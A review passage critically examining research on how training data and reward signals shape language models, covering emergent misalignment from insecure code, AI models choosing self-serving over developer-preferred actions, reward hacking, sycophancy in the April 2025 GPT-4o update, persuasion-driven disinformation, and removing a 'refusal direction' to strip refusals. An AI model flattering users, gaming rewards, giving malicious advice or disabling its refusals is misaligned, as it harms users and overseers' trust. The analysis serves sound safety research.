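The experiments above found error and sameness but did not look for harm. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) come closest in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, which tracks gender bias. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then retrained it five times on biographies it had written. In one version ("seeded"), each new biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human one, so nearly half the text was still human. In the other ("few-shot"), the model saw three human examples and wrote the whole biography.

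The accuracy gap in the table measures how much better the model recognises a person's profession for one gender than for the other. SoFA and CrowS-Pairs test for stereotypes, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Measure | Trained on human biographies | After five seeded rounds | After five few-shot rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between genders | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
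| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Stereotyped sentence preferred (CrowS-Pairs) | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| MMLU | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |
| Perplexity on that round's training data | 16.1 | 10.6 | 11.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general performance suffers. The first seeded round supports this, since the accuracy gap rose to 15.8 while the MMLU score barely changed. The later evidence is mixed. The gap in the few-shot version peaked at 18.8 in the second round, then fell, and the preference for stereotyped sentences hardly changed in either version. Training on the human biographies alone had raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so some of the later increase may come from the narrow subject matter.

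They also count falling perplexity as a sign that the models were still improving, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and text gets easier to predict as it becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real articles, and it rose.

The sampling temperature may explain why a common stereotype can grow while rare content disappears. Proskurina and colleagues generated the biographies at temperature 0.9. If the temperature acted on a single choice between two options, each round would raise the odds to the power of 1/0.9. A model that made 80% of its nurses women would then make 91% of them women after five rounds, while text that began at 1% of the output would fall to 0.04%. This can't be the full explanation for the seeded version, because the first 30 tokens of a biography often reveal the person's gender.

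Nobody appears to have tracked toxicity in the same way. If abuse starts out rare and nobody selects for it, sampling at a slightly low temperature should make it rarer with each generation. This would also remove harmless rare content, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable events are often the ones that matter to marginalised groups.

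## Experiments that change the training data

In the retraining experiments, the data changed as a by-product of sampling. Researchers can instead choose the data themselves and keep everything else the same to find out what determines a model's default output. Gehman and colleagues did this on a small scale by training GPT-2 further on clean or toxic documents. Later studies train models from scratch or change the data used to further train an existing assistant.

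### Toxic posts added to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained copies of Olmo-1B, a base model with about a billion parameters. Every copy learned from the same 20 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web pages with most toxic material removed. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, in amounts from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

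They used Perspective API to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful texts about demographic groups. The table compares the clean version with the 10% mixture. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss is the cross-entropy on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Intervention | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
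|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium activation steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Post-training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

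Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic on both tests, as the matching argument predicts. Including the posts helped only when the researchers tried to remove the toxicity.

Activation steering finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activations the other way during generation. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

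Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If unit vectors vᵢ and vⱼ represent two concepts, pushing the activations by α along vᵢ also moves them by α(vᵢ · vⱼ) along vⱼ. With an overlap (vᵢ · vⱼ) of 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity would also shift an unrelated concept by 0.8 units and make the writing worse. In a tiny test network, Li and colleagues found that concepts rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and that extra examples reduced the overlap. Olmo-1B provides less direct evidence. When 4chan data was included in its training, simple classifiers that read its activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average.

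Activation steering also raises the model's loss, so a fair comparison needs models with equal loss. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model both result in a loss near 2.87. At that loss, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The strongest setting gives the lowest toxicity scores but nearly doubles the 4chan model's perplexity.

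The last row of the table is more convincing. Post-training on preference pairs cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.0 for the 4chan model and 29.7 for the clean model, at almost the same loss. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage (25.8 against 28.0). Li and colleagues also report that strong activation steering lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one. With 200 prompts, that gap could well be due to chance.

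The steered models generally stopped improving or got worse once 4chan posts made up more than about 10% of the training data. The best share might be quite different for a larger model trained on more data.

### Filtering compared with rewriting

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text, code and mathematics. Two classifiers gave each web document a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5. The researchers then compared how often models trained on several versions of the data complied with harmful requests.

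The researchers took this measurement after two further stages of training. They first instruction-tuned each model on data that included examples of refusals, after which every model appeared safe. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning tends to weaken safety training. After this second stage, the model trained on raw web data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The one trained only on documents with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%, so strict filtering made the result slightly worse.

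Rewriting worked better. A language model turned documents with scores of 1 to 3 into explanations that put the harmful material in context. For example, the caption of a lynching postcard became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. Adding these texts to the safe documents brought compliance down to 33.6%. For the most harmful documents, the researchers generated dialogues in which an assistant declines a related request, which lowered compliance to 25.1%. Essays drawing moral lessons from the same material lowered it to 20.0%.

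The team next marked harmful passages in the pretraining data with a special tag. During generation, a search procedure discarded the half of its candidate texts that seemed most likely to lead to that tag, and the rate fell to 8.4%. The timing mattered, since the rate after mathematics training was about 30% when the team introduced the tag only during instruction tuning.

Maini and colleagues say strict filtering failed because the model never saw harmful text and so could not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but strict filtering also removes facts and varied writing, and a five-point difference between two trained models may be partly due to chance. Replacing the removed documents with equally varied harmless ones would test their explanation better.

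The stage of measurement explains most of the apparent conflict between these results and the usual finding that cleaner data produces a cleaner model. Li and colleagues' base models became more toxic when trained on more 4chan posts, which fits Friedrich and colleagues' result with image models. Harmful data helped after an intervention, in both Li and colleagues' toxicity tests and Maini and colleagues' refusal tests, because a model has to represent abuse before anyone can train it to avoid abuse.

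It is still unclear whether the harmful text has to be raw. A model trained on Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents can learn about lynching without being given a racist's account to imitate, so rewriting may offer the benefits of raw text without its drawbacks. Nobody has compared the two methods by training one model on 4chan posts and another on rewritten versions of the same posts, then giving both the same post-training.

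Li and colleagues' recipe is a bad choice for a model that nobody will steer. Maini and colleagues' recipe does help before post-training. The base model trained on their full recipe complied with 11% of harmful requests reworded as text to complete, compared with 44% for the standard base model. But its training data included examples of assistants declining requests and essays on why those requests were wrong. This is post-training material moved to an earlier stage, so "unsteered" doesn't describe the resulting model well.

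### What the data says about AI systems

Web text also contains stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A base model prompted to continue as an AI assistant might behave the way its training data describes AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying the text about AI.

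Their test has 4,174 questions. Each puts the model in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offers one action its developers would want and one that serves the AI's own interests. The researchers created synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar situations, and added them to the training data of two models, where they made up about 1% of the total. They wrote documents for 2,671 of the questions and left out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to them.

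| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance, since each question has two answers and the researchers presented them in both orders. Adding stories of misaligned AI raised the rate to roughly chance. The small base model therefore had little preference either way, and these figures are not evidence that it seeks power. Removing text about AI or adding favourable examples produced a clear preference for the good action.

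The favourable examples had by far the larger effect, but each matched question had about 2,800 documents describing the right choice in a similar situation, which is close to training on the test. The 6% result on held-back questions addresses much of this concern, but not all of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety, and the two sets probably have much in common.

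To see which effects last through post-training, Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained with favourable examples 9%. Without that instruction, the model trained with favourable examples chose it 13.2% of the time, slightly more often than before post-training. The researchers suggest that the post-training data dealt mainly with misuse by users and hardly at all with power-seeking by the AI.

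After post-training, the model trained on the stories of misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. This resembles Li and colleagues' result with 4chan, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The effect did not hold for every schedule, since some models trained on the bad examples late in pretraining remained more misaligned after post-training.

Adding good examples late in training was also efficient. Putting them into the last 1% of base-model training gave a score of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout. This lowered average performance on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The team lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other random seeds. A small model's multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a capable model would do with real tools.

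### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat versions 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. The base models' higher refusal rate for harmful requests suggests that models trained to imitate the web have some sense of what an assistant should do.

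The obvious explanation for the refusals is that the web now contains many ChatGPT transcripts. Two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, and their refusals often read like a chatbot's. Commenters on the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data, and that the makers of Qwen 2 had used synthetic text and instruction data in pretraining and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. Although both models are called base models, their training data reflects a good deal of deliberate selection.

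LLaMA 1 7B is the more informative case because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and in some of those the researchers induced, it claimed that it didn't understand or couldn't help. According to a reply in the comments, Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13% of the requests. When the prompt described a polite and helpful assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though again often by claiming that it wasn't able to help.

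Chatbot text therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it probably accounts for the familiar style and for some of the difference between 13% and the rates of newer models. Human writing also contains refusals, and a text that opens with a user making a criminal request to an "assistant" may well continue with a refusal. Another commenter suggested that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples if the character were called a "henchman" instead.

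Kissane and colleagues also averaged the models' activations for harmful and for harmless requests and took the difference as a "refusal direction". In Qwen and Gemma, removing this direction from the base model almost eliminated its refusals, and the direction from the chat version worked in the base model too. Chat training apparently strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. The same removal failed in LLaMA 1's base model, so its chat training may have created a new one.

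The 48% is a rough number. The researchers always picked the most likely token, so a request counts as refused if those tokens form a refusal, even if sampling at temperature 1 would usually produce something else. They also detected refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses unusual ones. The prompts labelled the speakers as user and assistant, which is a mild form of steering. Roughly half the requests still got no refusal, so post-training has to teach the model to refuse many dangerous requests. The experiment doesn't measure what a base model writes without a request.

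### Continued training on popular posts

One might expect engaging but shallow posts to make a model sensational. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four post-trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways. The first, based on engagement, classed posts as junk if they had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and used posts with over 100 tokens and no reactions as controls. The second, based on content, used GPT-4o-mini to separate sensational or superficial posts from better ones. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human raters 76% of the time.

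Each engagement dataset had about 1.2 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. Every model then received the same short round of instruction tuning. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, and the "original" model received the instruction tuning but was not trained on any posts.

| Measure | Original | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | Better posts | Sensational posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
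| Science questions with written reasoning, % correct | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy on a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |

Training on short, popular posts damaged the model's reasoning. Most of its mistakes came from answering without working through the problem, a natural result of training on texts that end after a sentence or two. Ten times as much instruction tuning repaired some of the damage, but the model still scored about 17 points below the original on the science questions.

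The evidence on harm is much weaker. Training on sensational posts, the closest test of the worry about sensational output, raised the risk score on AdvBench about as much as training on the better posts did (84.4 against 83.8). It raised the score more on another set of harmful requests (70.2 against 61.8). Nearly any continued training on posts seems to have eroded Llama's safety training, much as training on mathematics problems did in Maini and colleagues' experiment.

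When Xing and colleagues varied only the length of posts, short posts raised the AdvBench score by 28.6 points over long ones. Varying only popularity raised it by 6.4 points, so popularity wasn't the main cause either. For reasoning, popularity mattered more than length, and nobody has explained why.

The psychopathy score is the most striking result, but it rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the long, ignored posts. It also moved erratically as the share of junk increased, from 39.3 with 20% junk to 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%, which is poor evidence that a personality was forming. Most importantly for the question of drift, Xing and colleagues never let the models write freely to see whether their own output had become more sensational. By the matching argument it probably would have, since the models had just trained on such posts, but that would be imitation of new data rather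 than drift.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported that a model's output became worse than anything in its fine-tuning data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked about a tiresome husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The team called this emergent misalignment.

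After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without the training, it almost never gave such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing the results, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not show this effect. So neither fine-tuning in general nor flawed code alone is enough to cause it. Betley's team also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The second model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, whereas the insecure-code model still refused to provide a napalm recipe. This suggests that training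 on insecure code changed the character of the model's answers and did not simply remove its refusals.

The leading explanation is that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. A simplified Bayesian calculation, like the one for the Waluigi effect, shows how this could work and why the educational framing matters. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the assistant is competent and honest, a 0.94% chance that it is decent but careless about security, and a 0.06% chance that it is malicious. An honest assistant slips a flaw into its code 5% of the time, and the other two do so 90% of the time. After three flawed answers, the probability that the assistant is honest falls below 2%. The careless and malicious characters are equally likely to produce the flaws, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same,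 and the probability that the assistant is malicious rises only to about 6%.

If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, all three characters would write it, so the answers don't help identify which one is writing. Real fine-tuning is far less efficient than Bayes' rule, and the starting shares here were chosen to give a result near the observed rate. But the example shows that a character can start with a share well under 0.1% and still become noticeable.

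OpenAI researchers found more direct evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for similar features in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Amplifying a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Suppressing certain features in misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers back down to about 1% in some of them. Features picked at random had almost no effect.

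Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make a model malicious. The highest rate of malicious answers was 4.6%, in a model that also answered incoherently about a third of the time. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini generated from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. In the same model, pairs based on random documents raised it to 4.0%.

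Training a model on text about villains therefore has a different effect from training it on answers written in a villain's voice. The researchers suggest that the generated question-and-answer pairs link a character the model has already learned to the assistant's role. Their test can't rule out the simpler explanation that web pages are poor training data for a model designed to answer questions.

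### How well the effect replicates

Betley's team also produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on numbers with evil associations, such as 666. Other teams have produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and some have reported it after reinforcement learning. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of 40% for models trained on bad advice. But the effect from insecure code is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They compared how versions of each model fine-tuned on insecure and secure code completed 240 unfinished sentences. For one sentence that began with a betrayal of trust, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, and the insecure-code version wrote about fetching a gun.

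Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run, and seven showed it in neither. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), although the size used for GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop training after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but before its answers differed significantly from those of the secure-code version. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. Stopping early seems like sound advice, but a difference could have gone undetected, and a developer who doesn't suspect the data would have no reason to stop early.

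The length of training examples can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and sensible financial advice. At first, 40 sensible examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and later training on risky advice no longer affected it. But the researchers then noticed that the sensible answers were much longer. After they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again, so much of the apparent correction had come from the format of the answers.

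### What the near-zero starting rate means

Vetter and colleagues provide the clearest baseline. They trained versions of four models on either good or bad medical, legal and security advice, then asked them open-ended questions. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Those trained on good advice each gave at most one misaligned answer in 240, and together gave three in 2,880, or about 0.1%.

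This is strong evidence against a default tendency toward malice in these assistants. If they had one, ordinary fine-tuning that weakens some of their safety training should have exposed it, and it didn't. The experiments show instead that a small amount of harmful training can make the assistant answer as a character it could already imitate, just as other training can make it answer as a pirate.

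The capacity still matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model on data they haven't checked. Pretraining on favourable examples is not a proven protection either, since Tice and colleagues found that it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The 0.1% was also measured on models that had already been through post-training, so we can't infer from it how often a base model would give malicious answers to the same questions. Schreiber and Goldstein did include base models, and found that insecure code affected two of them in one run out of two. But they report the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code versions, so the starting level is unknown. Asking untouched base models the same innocent questions many thousands of times at temperature 1 would measure it.

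## Models rewarded for pleasing an audience

In the experiments above, models learned from documents or answers that researchers had chosen. Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, needs no examples of good answers. The model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely instead of fitting the model to a dataset. If the scores come from an audience, the model shifts toward whatever that audience likes, even if it is false or rare in human writing.

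### How a reward moves a model away from its data

An early demonstration came from OpenAI, where Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to write cheerful fiction. Paid labellers saw a passage from a book with four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each continuation y a score r(y) that predicted their choices. The team then trained GPT-2 to maximise this score minus a penalty:

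R(y) = r(y) − β · log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

P_old is the model before this training and P_new is the model being trained. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence between them, so it is called a KL penalty. It grows as the new model becomes more likely to produce texts that the old one would rarely have produced.

The distribution with the highest average R is

P_best(y) = P_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

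where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this into the first formula. The average of R becomes β · log Z − β · KL(P_new ‖ P_best), which is largest when the two distributions are the same. The result has the same form as the selection formula for retraining loops, with e^(r/β) in place of the chance that someone keeps an output. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

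Suppose 1% of a model's answers are flattering, and these score one point more than frank answers. The best distribution contains 7% flattering answers with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0.2, and more than 99% with β = 0.1. Answers with equal scores keep their old proportions relative to each other, so the flattering answers would be as fluent and varied as before.

Without the penalty, nothing keeps the text fluent. When GPT-2 was trained without it, using a classifier of Amazon reviews to supply the reward, it wrote strings of upbeat words such as "easily easily easily". The classifier scored these highly because it had been trained to recognise positive reviews, not to assess grammar.

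The penalty protects much less well against content that is fluent but rare. If a kind of text has probability p under the old model, the new model can write only that kind of text with a KL divergence of just log(1/p). Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 in their experiment on cheerful fiction. That is enough for a kind of text that appeared in one of every 22,000 continuations to appear in all of them. Gibberish is far rarer than that under the old model, but abuse and pornography may well not be.

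### A reversed sign

While changing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations that labellers would have liked least. The same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty within that reward, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Without the second reversal, the penalty would have become a bonus for strange text, and the output would probably have been incoherent.

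The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that letting any labeller halt the process could have prevented the problem.

This is the clearest case of a language model moving steadily toward harmful content, and the cause is known exactly. GPT-2 could already write such text, presumably because its training data contained some, but it didn't write only that until it was rewarded for it. The penalty kept the text fluent, as designed, which made the result worse because fluent obscenity is more harmful than gibberish.

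### Summaries that pleased the raters

A reward with the right sign can still favour behaviour its designers did not intend. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 comparisons by labellers for each. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, in 97% of cases for Reddit posts and 89% for news.

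The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The team suspects that labellers rewarded copied sentences because copying was quick to check for. Yet the copied summaries were also more truthful. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found that 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of each before training. Training a model to please people therefore doesn't necessarily make its output less truthful, if truthful output is the easiest way to please them.

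### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up tasks where honesty has less obvious appeal. They trained two post-trained models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. For each text, they gave the model a real product description, biography or article and instructed it to stay faithful to that source.

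For each of 1,024 sources per task, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they would buy, vote for or "like". GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character sketches. The paper's two example sketches describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the version that won the vote and discards the other. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments on both versions. Neither method uses an explicit KL penalty, though each run made only one pass through the data. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new sources per task.

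| Task | Model | Contests won after rejection fine-tuning | Contests won after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

GPT-4o checked each text for harm by answering yes-or-no questions, called probes. The next table gives the share of texts that received a "yes" and the relative change.

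| Probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections, populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Elections, populism | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
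| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Social media, unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
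| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and probe. El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning competitive success at the cost of alignment. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The most quoted one, a 188.6% rise in Qwen's inaccurate posts, amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Even after training, Qwen's rate was below Llama's. Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate by this measure while winning more contests. About a quarter of the speeches contained populist language before any training.

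The abstract combines figures from different runs, which makes the trade-off look neater than it does in the tables. The 6.3% gain in sales is from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from Llama with text feedback, where the sales gain was 5.9%. For elections, the 4.9% gain is from Llama with text feedback, but the increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The matching increases for Llama were 26.2% and 8.5%. Only the social-media figures all come from one run. All the gains are percentage points above an even split of contests, so a "6.3% increase in sales" doesn't mean that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

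### How much harm the audience caused

The probes' names suggest worse behaviour than the probes measure. The "disinformation" probes test only whether a text contains numbers or quantitative claims that are not explicitly in the source. A post by Qwen or Llama changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is a real error. But a correct sum of two numbers in the article could also count, while a false claim without numbers would not. The populism probe detects charged phrases such as "take back", which are common in human campaign speeches.

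Chance could explain many of the smaller changes. Llama's sales figures, for example, correspond to about 23 pitches out of 1,024 before text feedback and 27 after. Qwen's increase in social-media disinformation, from 17 posts to 49, is too large for chance to explain. The rise in populism is smaller relative to the noise, but it appeared in both models with both methods.

Even where harm clearly rose, it can't have caused most of the model's gain in win rate. After text feedback, an extra 3.1% of Qwen's posts contained invented numbers. If all of these posts won, and half would have won anyway, the invented numbers added about 1.6 points to the win rate, which rose by 7.5 points. At least about four-fifths of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier prose, so a developer could in principle keep most of the gain without the invented numbers.

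The audience's choices may not explain all of the harm either. Picking the better of two versions can at most double the share of any kind of text in the training set, but Qwen's rate more than doubled with both methods. Some of the excess may be chance, but fine-tuning can also make a model less careful whatever it is trained on, as Xing and colleagues found with posts from Twitter. Training on a randomly chosen version from each pair would show how much of the harm comes from fine-tuning alone, but El and Zou did not report such a control. In the sales results, Qwen's misrepresentation rose although it won hardly any more contests, which also suggests some other cause.

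The harm from rewarding models for pleasing an audience depends a good deal on who is in the audience. The harm was weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second audience, simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the country, although the models' average gains were larger than before on all three tasks. Populism rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

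Real people chose the sales pitch from the trained model, Llama with text feedback, in 56.2% of 925 comparisons covering 49 products, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is evidence that simulated buyers can stand in for real ones when judging appeal. But the survey asked only which of two descriptions would make people more likely to buy, so participants had little chance to catch a false claim. A customer who receives a phone case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review, and a reward based on those reactions might favour honesty.

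### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives a fuller account. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including ones to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy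 in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how a small change in the weighting of two signals could have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal and one point higher on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery has a net advantage of 2w − 1. If a model initially flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.1, training reduces flattery to about 3% when w = 0.4 but increases it to 65% when w = 0.6.

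OpenAI's standard tests had looked good. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had already trained the model to improve. If the ratings had rewarded the wrong behavior in training, they would also have made that behavior look good in the test.

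Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of positive signals from users. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said behaviour problems could now block a launch.

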